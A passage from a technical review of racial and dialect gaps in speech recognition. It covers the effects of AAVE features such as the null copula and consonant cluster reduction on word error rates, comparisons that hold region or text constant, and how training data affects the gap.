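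Cluster reduction did make the affected word itself harder to transcribe. The odds of an exact transcription are the probability of getting one divided by the probability of not getting one. The odds ratio here is the odds for words with full clusters divided by the odds for words with reduced clusters. If a system gets 60% of reduced words right, the odds are 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.16 raises the odds to 3.24 for full words, a success rate of 76%. Whisper's ratio of 1.23 would raise the rate only to 65%.

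A second analysis, with one row per cluster word, gave slightly larger increases in WER, ranging from 0.006 to 0.032. The increase was statistically significant for three systems. But this analysis counts an utterance once for each cluster word it contains. "They just told me the best idea" contains three, so its WER enters the data three times, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. When the researchers kept only utterances with a single cluster word, the effect was again significant only in the larger wav2vec 2.0 model.

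The null copula's effect is about the size one would expect if a system put the missing verb back. Each restored "is" would count as one insertion, and a WER rise of 0.097 to 0.136 equals 0.8 to 1.1 extra errors in an eight-word utterance. If so, the feature with the larger effect on WER might do less harm to meaning, because "he's a pastor" is still understandable, whereas "Tess" for "test" may not be. This is only a possible reading, because Mojarad and Tang did not examine what the systems wrote where the verb was missing.

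They suggest another reason why the null copula affected all five systems, based on work by Magaro and colleagues in which three recent recognisers beat human listeners on coherent sentences but only matched them when the words were scrambled. Systems that depend this heavily on familiar word sequences might all struggle when a speaker leaves out an expected word.

More accurate systems did not have smaller feature effects. The Kaldi system with ten times as much training data had a slightly lower overall WER, but its increase for the null copula was 0.136, compared with 0.097 for the other Kaldi system. The larger wav2vec 2.0 model also made fewer errors overall than the smaller one but had larger increases for both features. The study included only one version of Whisper, which at 39 million parameters is tiny by current standards, so the results may not apply to the systems people use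 now.

Recording conditions may explain part of the null copula result. In the utterances with both kinds of site, the examples with "is" or "are" came mostly from the recent, digital Washington interviews, while the null copulas also came from older tapes. If tape noise produced most of the effect, the increase should be large in these utterances, but it was smaller, at 0.030 to 0.090. This is mild evidence against a purely technical explanation, though these utterances may also have been longer, which would dilute the effect of one missing word.

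### Both features in one utterance

The two features might do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects, because an error on "tes" could set off the "domino effect" that Martin and Tang proposed for habitual "be". Mojarad and Tang tested this by adding an interaction term, which measures how far the combined effect departs from that sum.

The interaction did not improve the predictions for any system. The estimated combined effect was 0.010 to 0.031 smaller than the sum of the separate effects, but the 95% confidence intervals ran from about 0.08 below that sum to 0.04 above it. An extra 0.04 would be larger than the whole estimated effect of cluster reduction, so compounding that matters in practice remains possible. Cluster reduction also changes WER so little that adding the effects and multiplying them give almost the same prediction.

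A test on the cluster words themselves is more informative. In four of the five systems, the odds of an exact transcription were 1.5 to 1.8 times as high for full clusters as for reduced ones. In all five, the odds for cluster words were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high when the utterance had its verb as when the verb was missing. The researchers again found no sign that either feature made the other's effect worse. One of their 30 interaction tests was significant, but chance alone would produce one or two.

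The result for cluster words also suggests that a null copula causes recognition errors beyond the place where the verb is missing. But utterances without the verb probably also contain more of other AAVE features, which the researchers did not label.

*Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) reports larger effects when hesitations and imprecise articulation combine. This is compatible with the earlier finding, despite the apparent conflict, because two features that each hurt recognition should hurt it more together than either does alone, even if their effects only add up.

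### Two utterances with the same density

The estimates for the larger wav2vec 2.0 model show how density can be misleading. Suppose the model has an illustrative WER of 0.35 on ten-word utterances without AAVE features, and each reduced cluster adds 0.029.

| Invented utterance | AAVE features | Density | Expected WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She was the best cook any of us ever knew", with "bes" | One reduced cluster | 0.1 | 0.38 |
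| "She the only one who knows how to get there" | One null copula | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| "She was the best cook on the east side then", with "bes" and "eas" | Two reduced clusters | 0.2 | 0.41 |

The first two utterances have the same density, but the system would make one more error on the second. The third has twice the density of the second and a lower expected error rate. The contrast would be sharper with Whisper's estimates, because its increase for a null copula is 23 times its increase for a reduced cluster.

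### Doubts about the effect of cluster reduction

The labels for the two features are not equally reliable. People labelled or checked the null copulas, while the aligner alone labelled the clusters. The aligner agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with the other 41%. Since the annotators often disagreed with each other, there is no firm standard for judging the aligner.

Random labelling mistakes make an effect look smaller because each group contains words that belong in the other. If reduced and full clusters were equally common and the aligner mislabelled 20% of each, the measured effect would be 60% of the real one; at 36%, it would be 28%. In the second case, the larger wav2vec 2.0 model's measured effect of 0.029 would correspond to a real effect of about 0.10, close to that of the null copula.

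That is an extreme case, since a label that disagrees with one annotator may still be right. Labelling mistakes could also exaggerate the effect. In a noisy recording, the aligner may miss a final "t" that the speaker pronounced, and the noise will also make the recogniser do worse. The finding that cluster reduction barely raises WER is therefore much less secure than the finding that the null copula raises it.

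Mojarad and Tang's 2025 study of the Washington interviews gives similar figures for the larger wav2vec 2.0 model, but it does not settle the matter because it used the same kind of aligner without a human check. The table shows the study's estimates of the increase in WER for utterances with reduced pronunciations.

| Pronunciation | Extra WER without a language model | Extra WER with a language model |
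|---|---|---|
| Reduced cluster ("tes") | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| "-in'" for "-ing" | 0.040 | 0.030 |

The increase for a reduced cluster was about the same with and without a language model. It may occur because shorter words sound like more other words. The reduced form of "test" has 21 "neighbours", words that differ from it by one sound, such as "guess" and "ten". But on words that speakers often shorten, the system wrote a neighbour of the spoken word in only 7.9% of its mistakes without the language model and 3.3% with it. Most of these mistakes must therefore have another cause.

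Age had a larger effect than either pronunciation. The estimated WER for speakers under 19 was higher than for speakers in their twenties, by 0.158 without the language model and 0.108 with it. A study that only counted features would attribute some of this difference to dialect if teenagers also used more AAVE.

### What the systems retain of a dropped consonant

If cluster reduction does little damage, the reason may be that recognisers can still work out which consonant the speaker dropped. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) looked for information about the dropped consonant inside wav2vec 2.0 base and Whisper small. Both models process audio through 12 layers in sequence, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers. Mojarad and Tang trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the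 numbers from each layer. If the probe can predict a property of the speech from those numbers, the layer contains information about that property.

The researchers used 6,760 words from Washington and Detroit interviews, split almost evenly between full and reduced clusters, and tested each probe on speakers not included in its training data. The probes distinguished reduced from full clusters with roughly 70 to 80% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance. So the aligner's labels reflect consistent differences in the sound, though a probe could also learn the aligner's systematic mistakes.

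A second test used words ending in "nt" and "nd", such as "went" and "hand", which both end in "n" when speakers drop the last consonant. The researchers trained probes on the models' representations of the "n" in reduced words to predict whether the missing consonant was "t" or "d", then tested them on words with full clusters. Accuracy peaked near the ninth layer, at about 93.5% for wav2vec 2.0 and 95% for Whisper, so the representations of a reduced "n" still differ depending on which consonant is missing.

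Mojarad and Tang conclude that the models represent reduced clusters as systematic variants of the full ones. This may be partly because a "t" or "d" affects how people pronounce the sounds before it. Probes could often distinguish reduced from full clusters using only the consonant before the missing one, which supports this explanation.

But the models processed the whole utterance, and although the researchers kept speakers separate between training and testing, the same words could appear in both. A probe could therefore have learned that a certain word ends in "d" without detecting any trace of the "d" in the sound. That might not matter for transcription, since the goal is to recognise the word.

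The probing results show that the information is available, but they don't show that a system uses it when writing a transcript. The researchers studied only the part of Whisper that represents the audio, and a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had not yet been trained to output letters. The later steps could still produce "tes", "Tess" or nothing.

### Rare features and common ones

A feature's share of all errors depends on how often it occurs as well as on how much damage it does each time:

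extra errors per word = occurrences per word × extra errors per occurrence.

Null copulas are rare in running speech. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, had a linguist mark five grammar features in 500 turns of at least five words from CORAAL interviews. The null copula was the most frequent of the five, but it appeared in only 32 turns, and habitual "be" appeared in 14. The interviewers were African American and knew the interviewees well, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to have suppressed the features. Turns averaged about 21 words, which suggests around three null copulas per 1,000 words.

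Sound features are much more common. The snippets that Koenecke and colleagues' linguist coded contained about 75 sound features per 1,000 words. The table converts the increases in WER into errors per feature for an eight-word utterance, based on an assumed 30 reduced clusters among those 75 features.

| System | Feature | Occurrences per 1,000 words | Extra errors each | Extra errors per 1,000 words |
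|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | Null copula | 3 | 1.04 | 3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | Reduced cluster | 30 | 0.23 | 7 |
| Whisper tiny | Null copula | 3 | 0.94 | 3 |
| Whisper tiny | Reduced cluster | 30 | 0.04 | 1 |

For the larger wav2vec 2.0 model, each reduced cluster adds less than a quarter as many errors as each null copula, but reduced clusters would cause more than twice as many errors in total. For the two features to contribute equally, reduced clusters would have to be about four and a half times as common as null copulas for this model, and 23 times as common for Whisper. No single ranking of features will therefore hold for every recogniser. Mojarad and Tang recommend prioritising grammar features in training and test data because the null copula has the larger effect, but they acknowledge that a rare feature with a large effect may add fewer errors overall than a common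 feature with a small one.

How much each feature adds to the gap between Black and white speakers also depends on how often white speakers use it. *New Perspectives on African American Language* lists the missing copula among the features that distinguish AAVE from white varieties in kind, and cluster reduction among those that differ in rate. Nearly all the errors from null copulas would therefore add to the gap, while errors from reduced clusters would add to it only to the extent that Black speakers reduce more clusters. If white speakers reduced 20 clusters per 1,000 words and Black speakers 30, cluster reduction would add only about two errors per 1,000 words to the larger wav2vec 2.0 model's gap, instead of seven. Mojarad and Tang had no recordings of white speakers, so they can't measure either contribution.

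### What a count can hide

Density can predict errors even if most of the features it counts don't cause any. Suppose a tenth of every speaker's AAVE features are null copulas, and these cause all the extra errors. Speakers with twice the density have twice as many null copulas and twice as many extra errors, so density predicts the errors perfectly. An engineer who concluded that all the features contributed equally would spend most of the effort on features that cause none.

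The measured effects are too small to account for the link between density and errors, unless the aligner made many mistakes. The coded snippets had seven sound features for every grammar feature. If every sound feature caused as many errors as a reduced cluster and every grammar feature as many as a null copula, the larger wav2vec 2.0 model would make about 0.33 extra errors per feature. Chang and colleagues found about one extra error per feature for a recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0.

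Other sound features, such as a missing "r" or a changed vowel, may cause more recognition errors than cluster reduction does. Snippets with more features may also have had poorer audio quality. But if labelling mistakes hid most of the effect of cluster reduction and the real increase in WER is 0.10, the estimate rises to 0.83 errors per feature, and most of the discrepancy disappears. Hand-coding a few thousand clusters with better agreement between annotators would show which explanation is right.

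Communities differ in how much their speakers use sound features relative to grammar features, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether weighting features predicts errors better than counting them. The table uses the separate sound and grammar densities from Johnson and colleagues and the Whisper weights above (0.04 extra errors per sound feature and 0.94 per grammar feature). The last column gives Li and colleagues' error rates for a larger Whisper model.

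| Community | Sound features per word | Grammar features per word | Predicted extra WER | Whisper WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester | 0.041 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.14 |
| Washington, DC (2015–2017) | 0.083 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.20 |
| Lower East Side | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.27 |
| Valdosta | 0.122 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.19 |
| Princeville | 0.166 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.33 |

Weighting the features helps explain why the Lower East Side has a high error rate despite its low total dialect density. Its speakers use about four times as many grammar features as Rochester's, so the weights correctly predict a higher word error rate there. But the predicted difference is less than 0.02, and the actual difference is 0.13.

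The weights do worse on Valdosta, where they predict nearly as many extra errors as in Princeville, but Whisper's error rate there was about the same as in Washington. Some of the grammar figures may also reflect differences between annotators, since different teams coded different communities. With these weights, the mixture of features explains little of the difference between communities, though it might explain some differences between individual utterances.

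## Comparisons that hold region, recording or text constant

The Black and white speakers in Koenecke and colleagues' study were recorded in different regions, with different equipment and by different interviewers. The study had no white speakers from Princeville and no Black speakers from Sacramento, so its recordings cannot be used to separate the effect of race from the effect of place.

Other researchers have held some of these factors constant, usually by accepting fewer speakers or less natural speech.

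### The same words from different places

*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017) compares the errors YouTube made in captioning people who read the same list of words. The recordings came from the "accent tag", an online trend in which people describe where they come from and read words whose pronunciation varies by region, such as "caught" and "pecan". Tatman chose eight men and eight women from each of five places (California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland).

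Scottish speakers got reliably worse captions than American or New Zealand speakers. Tatman reports no reliable difference among the three American places, which slightly weakens the concern that living in California gave the white speakers in the 2020 study an advantage. But the sample had only 16 people per place, and they recorded themselves on whatever equipment they had. Tatman also had no information on race and chose not to guess it, so the audit can't show whether a racial gap exists within a region.

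Captions were less accurate for women than for men, whereas in the 2020 results the systems did worst on Black men. To test whether higher voices were the cause, Tatman recorded one woman reading the list and shifted the pitch up and down by as much as 60 hertz. The captions for the seven versions had nine errors in 434 words in total, and pitch made no significant difference. With so few errors, the test had little chance of detecting an effect. Captions can be this accurate when someone reads slowly and clearly into a headset in a quiet room.

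A second audit, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017), added race and compared YouTube's captions with Microsoft's Bing Speech on four American dialects. YouTube's error rates differed significantly by race and were lowest for white speakers. Bing's also differed by race, but not by enough to rule out chance. Neither system had a reliable gender gap this time, so the difference between men and women seems to depend on the sample.

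### Four groups in Washington State

The Pacific Northwest English corpus allows a comparison within one region. Alicia Wassink's group at the University of Washington recorded long-term residents of Washington State, all native English speakers. In *Uneven success*, Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022) ran some of these recordings through CLOx, a transcription tool that uses Microsoft's speech service, and compared Black, white and ChicanX (Mexican American) speakers with speakers from the Yakama, a Native American nation in the state.

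*Uneven success* (Wassink, 2021), a lecture that preceded the article, gives figures for 16 speakers, only three of them Black and four white. Each speaker had a conversation, played word games and read a fable aloud. The team then checked the transcripts by hand and coded each error by the sound pattern involved, such as "den" for "then".

| Group | Words | Coded errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
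| White | 19,142 | 1.6 |
| Black | 22,773 | 3.6 |
| Yakama | 22,695 | 6.3 |
| ChicanX | 9,174 | 6.6 |

Black speakers had more than twice as many errors as white speakers from the same state, but Wassink lists only the Yakama and ChicanX groups as significantly different from the white group. These figures come from the team's own coding and are not word error rates, so only the ratio is suitable for comparison with other studies. About 70% of all errors occurred in conversation, perhaps partly because the conversations contained most of the words.

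The team's coding also linked few errors to particular dialect features. In the Black speakers' transcripts, the named features together made up about 7% of the errors. Dropped consonants in final clusters made up 1%, and d-like "th" sounds rounded to zero. Errors that fitted no sound pattern, such as "changing" for "digging", made up 22%, compared with 1% among white speakers. The published article attributes 20% of errors across all four groups to its 18 sound variables. The other 80% include errors involving names or hesitations and errors that nobody could classify.

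In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) used the same corpus but held the words constant as well as the region. Sixteen speakers, two men and two women from each group, read words in the sentence "write ___ today". In 2022, the researchers ran these consistent, high-quality recordings through four commercial systems on default settings.

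| System | Black | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Amazon | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Google | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The average gap in error rate between Black and white speakers was 0.05, about a third of the 0.16 gap in 2020. Apple's and Google's systems had gaps of 0.10 and Amazon's had a gap of 0.02. IBM's had none, although in 2020 it had made twice as many errors on Black speakers' recordings of identical phrases as on white speakers'. Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across systems, which fits Apple's and Google's results better than IBM's.

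The sentence frame probably makes the gap look smaller, because two of every three words were "write" and "today", repeated hundreds of times. If every error fell on the middle word, error rates of 0.20 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers would mean that the systems got 60% and 45% of those words wrong. Some errors fell elsewhere, such as "into da" for "in today", so the real difference on the middle word is likely smaller than 15 percentage points.

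### Which features went with the errors

Everyone read the same sentences, so grammar could not cause the gap in this experiment. Scott and colleagues conclude that sound is the main source of bias in commercial systems, but their experiment can't show how much grammar matters in conversation because speakers had no chance to use AAVE grammar.

The researchers point to two vowel patterns in particular. Some speakers in the sample pronounced "cot" and "caught" differently, while many people in the western United States pronounce them alike. Some also pronounced "pin" and "pen" alike. The table combines the researchers' counts for the four systems, so each pronunciation counts four times, once for each system that tried to recognize the word.

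| Pronunciation | Black: errors / chances | White: errors / chances |
|---|---|---|
| "Cot" and "caught" kept apart | 18/52 (35%) | 9/64 (14%) |
| "Pin" and "pen" alike | 12/64 (19%) | 5/56 (9%) |
| Final cluster reduced | 6/96 (6%) | 12/140 (9%) |

The systems made mistakes on the two vowel patterns about twice as often when the speaker was Black, but they made mistakes on cluster reduction less often. The thesis behind the paper, *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors from Major Commercial Automatic Speech Recognition* (Scott, 2023), also found that cluster reduction was more strongly associated with errors for Yakama and white speakers than for Black speakers.

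If a feature caused the errors by itself, it should cause them at about the same rate in anyone's speech. The vowel features didn't, which suggests that something else about the Black speakers' voices made those words harder to recognize. However, the counts are small enough for chance to play a large part, and the Black speakers' counts come from only three people.

The three patterns together also coincided with only 36 of the 6,305 errors that the four systems made on Black speakers' words and 26 of the 4,951 on white speakers' words, about half a percent in each case. Even if the patterns caused all of these errors, eliminating those errors would barely change either group's error rate. The other eight of the eleven features the researchers marked may have contributed more, but the published counts don't support the claim that the two vowel patterns drive the gap.

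The word list may have hidden much of the speakers' dialect, because people tend to speak more carefully when they read aloud and a fixed sentence leaves no room for a null copula or habitual "be". In these recordings, Black speakers reduced an average of 8 consonant clusters each and white speakers 8.75, so the groups hardly differed on the feature that researchers most often use to illustrate AAVE pronunciation. Three of the four systems still transcribed the Black speakers less accurately.

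A dialect density count might also miss the distinction between the vowels in "cot" and "caught." White speakers in much of the eastern United States make it too, so an annotator listing departures from Mainstream American English might not mark it. A speech recognition system could still misrecognize these vowels if its training data came mostly from people who merge them.

### Rhythm, which a feature count leaves out

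In *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai and Holliday (2023) tested whether speech rhythm affects recognition. They recorded 20 Black high school students in Pennsylvania, who identified as AAVE speakers, and 19 white adults from Pennsylvania and Tennessee. Everyone read the first paragraph of the Rainbow Passage, a standard text in speech research. The researchers split the readings into 496 phrases and dropped those with hesitations, self-corrections or background noise.

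They then calculated seven measures of rhythm for each phrase. One is the share of time that vowels take up. The others describe how much the lengths of vowel or consonant stretches vary, either across the whole phrase or from one stretch to the next. The measure that turned out to matter was VarcoV, which adjusts the variation in vowel length for speaking rate:

VarcoV = 100 × (standard deviation of vowel durations) / (mean vowel duration).

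A phrase with vowels of 60, 100 and 140 milliseconds has a VarcoV of 40, while one with vowels of 90, 100 and 110 milliseconds has a VarcoV of 10 and sounds much more even.

Deepgram, a commercial recogniser, had a word error rate about 0.084 higher for the Black students than for the white adults. The Black students' vowel durations also varied less, with an average VarcoV 6.5 points lower. Two other measures differed slightly between the groups but fell just short of statistical significance, and four did not differ.

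Lai and Holliday tested only three measures as predictors of errors, the ones that differed or nearly differed. Only VarcoV had a significant result. When vowel lengths varied more, Black students' phrases had more errors and white adults' phrases had fewer.

Rhythm may help explain why some Black speakers' phrases are harder to transcribe than others. It can't explain the gap between the groups in the same way, because the Black students' vowels varied less on average. Given the trend among their own phrases, that should have lowered their error rate.

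The study holds the text constant, and with it vocabulary and grammar, but nearly everything else varies. The Black speakers were 15 to 19 years old and the white speakers 19 to 61. The researchers recorded the students at school and the adults over the internet, and each interviewer was the same race as the participant. Age alone could produce the gap, since the extra errors that Mojarad and Tang estimated for speakers under 19 exceed the whole gap in this study.

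The analysis of rhythm and errors also treats phrases as independent, although each speaker contributed about a dozen. Lai and Holliday justify this by showing that error rates in successive phrases were barely correlated. That check is reasonable, but a speaker who is slightly harder to transcribe throughout could still influence the result.

Lai and Holliday also suggest investigating creaky voice, a low, irregular vibration of the vocal folds. Like rhythm, it would not show up in a count of dropped consonants and missing verbs.

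### Patients and nurses with the same microphones

*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) studied conversations between nurses and patients during home visits in New York City, which are closer to the speech most people need transcribed than lists read aloud. Each nurse and patient wore a small wireless microphone, and the device stored their voices on separate channels. This removes the main weakness of the Lower East Side interviews, where the speakers had no microphone of their own.

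The team recorded 16 Black and 19 white patients but scored only ten, five from each group, choosing the longest recordings with little background noise. Research assistants transcribed 860 patient utterances word for word, including fillers and repetitions. The team decided against commercial transcribers, whose work had a 14% word error rate when the team checked it.

| System | Median WER, Black patients | Median WER, white patients | Gap | p-value |
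|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general service | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.016 |
| Amazon, medical service | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.0012 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Amazon's two services had gaps almost the same size as the gap found in 2020, even though all the recordings came from one city and used identical equipment. Whisper had a small gap, but it got most words wrong for both groups, so the result is weak evidence of how it handles AAVE. The researchers also ran wav2vec 2.0 but excluded it from the comparison because its transcripts were so poor.

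The sound was good, so these high error rates need another explanation. Zolnoori and colleagues attribute them particularly to short utterances. Amazon's general service had an average error rate of 0.86 on utterances of fewer than five words and 0.37 on those of more than eleven. It often transcribed the words correctly but attributed them to the nurse. Each of these words adds to the patient's error rate, though the mistake has nothing to do with pronunciation.

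Speaker confusion could have affected the Black patients more. They averaged 95 utterances in 15 minutes, compared with 77 in 16 minutes for the white patients, so their conversations probably switched speakers more often. Utterances averaged nearly 13 words in both groups. Giving each system only the patient's channel would show how much of the gap comes from confusing the speakers.

The researchers did not measure dialect features, so the gap can't be linked to dialect density. The patients were New Yorkers in their sixties and seventies who may have grown up anywhere, and the researchers didn't report where. The five Black and five white patients could also have differed in health, which affects older people's speech. Amazon's services made more mistakes on place names and personal names for white patients, which suggests that they did not have a general difficulty with Black patients'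 vocabulary.

### Separating a group from the people in it

The home-care study had five patients per group, so one person with an unusual voice could shift a group's average a long way. Its p-values come from a test that evidently compared the study's hundreds of utterances, but utterances from the same person are not independent evidence.

Liu and colleagues, at what is now Meta, used mixed-effects regression, as Mojarad and Tang later did, to compare groups. Their version predicts the number of errors in each utterance, using a Poisson distribution, which is a standard description of counts. For utterance j by speaker i,

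log λᵢⱼ = log Nᵢⱼ + μ_group(i) + rᵢ + θ·xᵢⱼ,

where λ is the expected number of errors and N the number of words spoken. The term μ is the group's own level, r is how far the speaker departs from it, and x contains anything else the researchers measured, such as age or background noise, with θ as the weights.

The model works on a logarithmic scale, so the effects of its terms multiply. If a group's error rate is 0.20 and a speaker in that group has an r of 0.4, that speaker's error rate is higher by a factor of about 1.5 (the exponential of 0.4), and a ten-word utterance should contain about three errors. The exponential of the difference between two groups' μ terms gives the ratio of their error rates, after adjusting for the other terms.

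Liu and colleagues tested the new model on simulated data in which the two groups had the same underlying error rate. In one simulation, each group had 100 speakers, and the standard deviation between speakers was 0.4 on the log scale. The usual approach, which compares the two error rates and resamples the data to estimate uncertainty, wrongly found a significant gap 42.6% of the time. The new model did so 5.2% of the time, close to the 5% expected at a 95% confidence level.

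In another simulation, an outside factor raised errors by 11% and was present in 90% of one group's utterances and 10% of the other's. The usual approach produced a false gap between the groups 83.3% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the model that included the factor.

A similar problem appeared with real recordings. With the usual approach, men had significantly fewer errors than women on one set of audiobook readings and significantly more on another. Neither difference was significant under the model. Each set had 40 speakers or fewer.

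The method can also help separate wording from sound. Liu and colleagues added a numerical summary of each sentence to the model, so any remaining gap should come mainly from how people spoke. Their summary averages the numbers for individual words and ignores word order, so it is a weak control for AAVE grammar. They applied the method to gender, not race.

Regression cannot adjust for a factor that coincides exactly with the group, as living in California did with being white in the 2020 data. Similarly, if each person appears in only one recording, the speaker term combines the effects of the voice, the microphone and the room. The model then gives a more realistic margin of error, but it cannot be used to determine which of the three caused the errors.

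### The size of the gap under these controls

Liu and colleagues' model gives a way to put the studies on a common scale, which none of the research teams did. If speakers differ by 0.4 on the log scale, the margin of error for the ratio of two groups' error rates depends mostly on the number of people:

standard error of log ratio ≈ 0.4 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of speakers in the two groups. The value 0.4 is an assumption, but the audiobook results imply a similar spread. The intervals below are therefore rough, and for the smallest samples they are probably too narrow.

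| Comparison | Black / white speakers | Ratio of WERs | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues, average of five systems | 73 / 42 | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Zolnoori and colleagues, Amazon general service | 5 / 5 | 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.5 |
| Scott and colleagues, average of four systems | 4 / 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 to 2.3 |
| Zolnoori and colleagues, Whisper | 5 / 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.7 |

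When researchers held region, recording or text constant, Black speakers still had higher error rates than white speakers in most comparisons. IBM's tie on the word list is the clearest exception. The size of the gap is much less certain. The ratios in the smaller studies are lower than in 2020, but two of the three intervals include both no gap and the full 2020 gap. Scott and colleagues report a highly significant difference between groups, but with four speakers in each, that result depends on speakers within a group being unusually alike.

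The gap also depends on the type of speech. The absolute gap was 0.05 on the word list and 0.08 on the set text, compared with 0.17 for Amazon's services on conversations with nurses. Careful reading suppresses dialect features and makes recognition easier for everyone, so controlling for region can't be the only explanation for the small gaps on read speech. The conversations with nurses are closer in style to the 2020 interviews, and their gap is about as large.

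These comparisons also test older systems. Scott and colleagues presented their results in May 2026 but tested systems from 2022. The newest recogniser in these studies is Whisper large-v3, from 2023, which failed for nearly everyone in the home-care recordings. Ginjala and colleagues also found a gap in their 2026 analysis of Fair-Speech, which has far more speakers, but they did not adjust for region or microphone distance.

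The Pacific Northwest English corpus, with 68 white speakers and five Black ones, is too small to settle the size of the gap within a region. By the formula that Herron and colleagues use, reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 in error rate takes about 140 speakers per group if individual error rates have a standard deviation of 0.15.

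## What happens to the gap when systems train on more AAVE

Training experiments avoid some of the problems of comparing small groups of speakers, because researchers can change the recogniser and keep the test recordings the same. If recognisers make errors on AAVE because their training data included little of it, adding more should reduce errors on Black speakers' recordings more than on white speakers' recordings. If poor audio causes the errors, training on clean recordings of AAVE should help much less, because the system still can't recognise a final "t" that tape hiss has covered.

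But a model trained on AAVE interviews also learns how interviews sound, what people talk about in them and whether the transcribers wrote down every "um". To isolate the effect of AAVE, researchers would need to train a second copy of the model on the same amount of mainstream speech from the same kind of recording. They would also need to test on white speakers to measure the gap and not just the error rate on AAVE.

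### AAVE's share of the training data

Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, examined the voice searches that Google had paid people to transcribe for training. Southern states supplied 5% of the recordings, and software classified 2% of those as AAVE. So about one recording in a thousand was identified as AAVE, not counting AAVE speakers elsewhere in the country.

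Recordings from a product also understate how much AAVE its users speak. Heldreth (2023) points out in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* that Black users have learned to change their voices when they talk to devices, so Google's product recordings rarely contain their natural speech. Poor recognition of AAVE therefore reduces the amount of AAVE available for training.

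Amazon's training data had a similar shortage for one demographic group. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) looked for the users whom Amazon's voice assistant served worst. They chose 431 ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents shared a demographic characteristic, which they do not name. Those areas supplied less than 1% of the training data. The group may not be Black Americans, so this is not evidence about AAVE.

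Training text matters too, because many recent recognisers use a large language model to produce the transcript. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a public ranking of recognisers, and at least six of its ten most accurate systems on short English recordings work this way. These language models are trained on huge collections of web text before they process any speech.

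Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 such collections with software that estimates whether a document is in AAVE. The share of AAVE documents ranged from 0.0009%, in a collection limited to educational text, to the 0.18% given earlier. Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers of AAVE checked 1,054 of the documents the software flagged in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They found AAVE features in 45% of the documents with the lowest scores and only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

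Filtering makes the shortage worse. The makers of C4 removed pages that contained words on a block list, which cut the collection by about 8% but the documents flagged as AAVE by 37%. The null copula, which Mojarad and Tang linked to the larger rise in errors, was the most common AAVE feature before filtering and much rarer afterwards. A language model trained on the filtered text would have seen few sentences like "he a pastor". But if grammar accounts for only about an eighth of the gap, as the figures for habitual "be" suggest, better training text would not close much of it.

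### Fewer errors or a narrower gap

Chang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Dorn in which models trained only on AAVE did 18.6% better than models trained on a mixture of AAVE and mainstream speech. They take this to mean that the gap comes from too little AAVE in training data, and that the sounds of AAVE are not inherently harder to recognise.

Dorn's result supports the first half of that argument less directly than it seems to. Dorn tested a specialised model on its own variety, where most specialised models do well, and did not measure the gap. A company that wanted to use such a model would also need to know in advance which users speak AAVE.

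The size of the gap also depends on how one measures it. Suppose a system has a WER of 0.30 for Black speakers and 0.20 for white speakers, and training halves both. The difference falls from 0.10 to 0.05, but Black speakers still get 50% more errors. A user dictating a letter will notice the smaller difference, but the unchanged ratio is more relevant to whether something specific to AAVE is still causing errors.

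### Google's dialect classifier

Garg and colleagues tried to find more AAVE in recordings that Google already had. They trained a classifier to tell AAVE from other varieties, using about 20 hours of CORAAL interviews and 23 hours of AAVE from YouTube. For contrast, they used mainstream YouTube videos and a public collection of Americans reading sentences aloud.

The team then ran the classifier on untranscribed voice searches from the South and from the 70 largest metropolitan areas. The classifier selected about 8.4 million searches, or 1.8% of the total. The team transcribed these with a larger recogniser and used them to fine-tune a smaller one already trained on ordinary voice searches. The table gives results on southern AAVE and on speech from mostly mainstream regions.

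| AAVE used for fine-tuning | WER, AAVE | WER, mainstream | Difference | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.065 | 0.052 | 0.013 | 25% |
| From the large cities | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.009 | 17% |
| From the South | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.006 | 11% |
| Both | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.008 | 15% |

With both sources, the error rate on AAVE fell by 7.7% and the relative gap by about 39%, while the error rate on mainstream speech did not rise. This result took some tuning. An earlier attempt, in which each training example changed the model more, had error rates of 0.062 on AAVE and 0.053 on mainstream speech.

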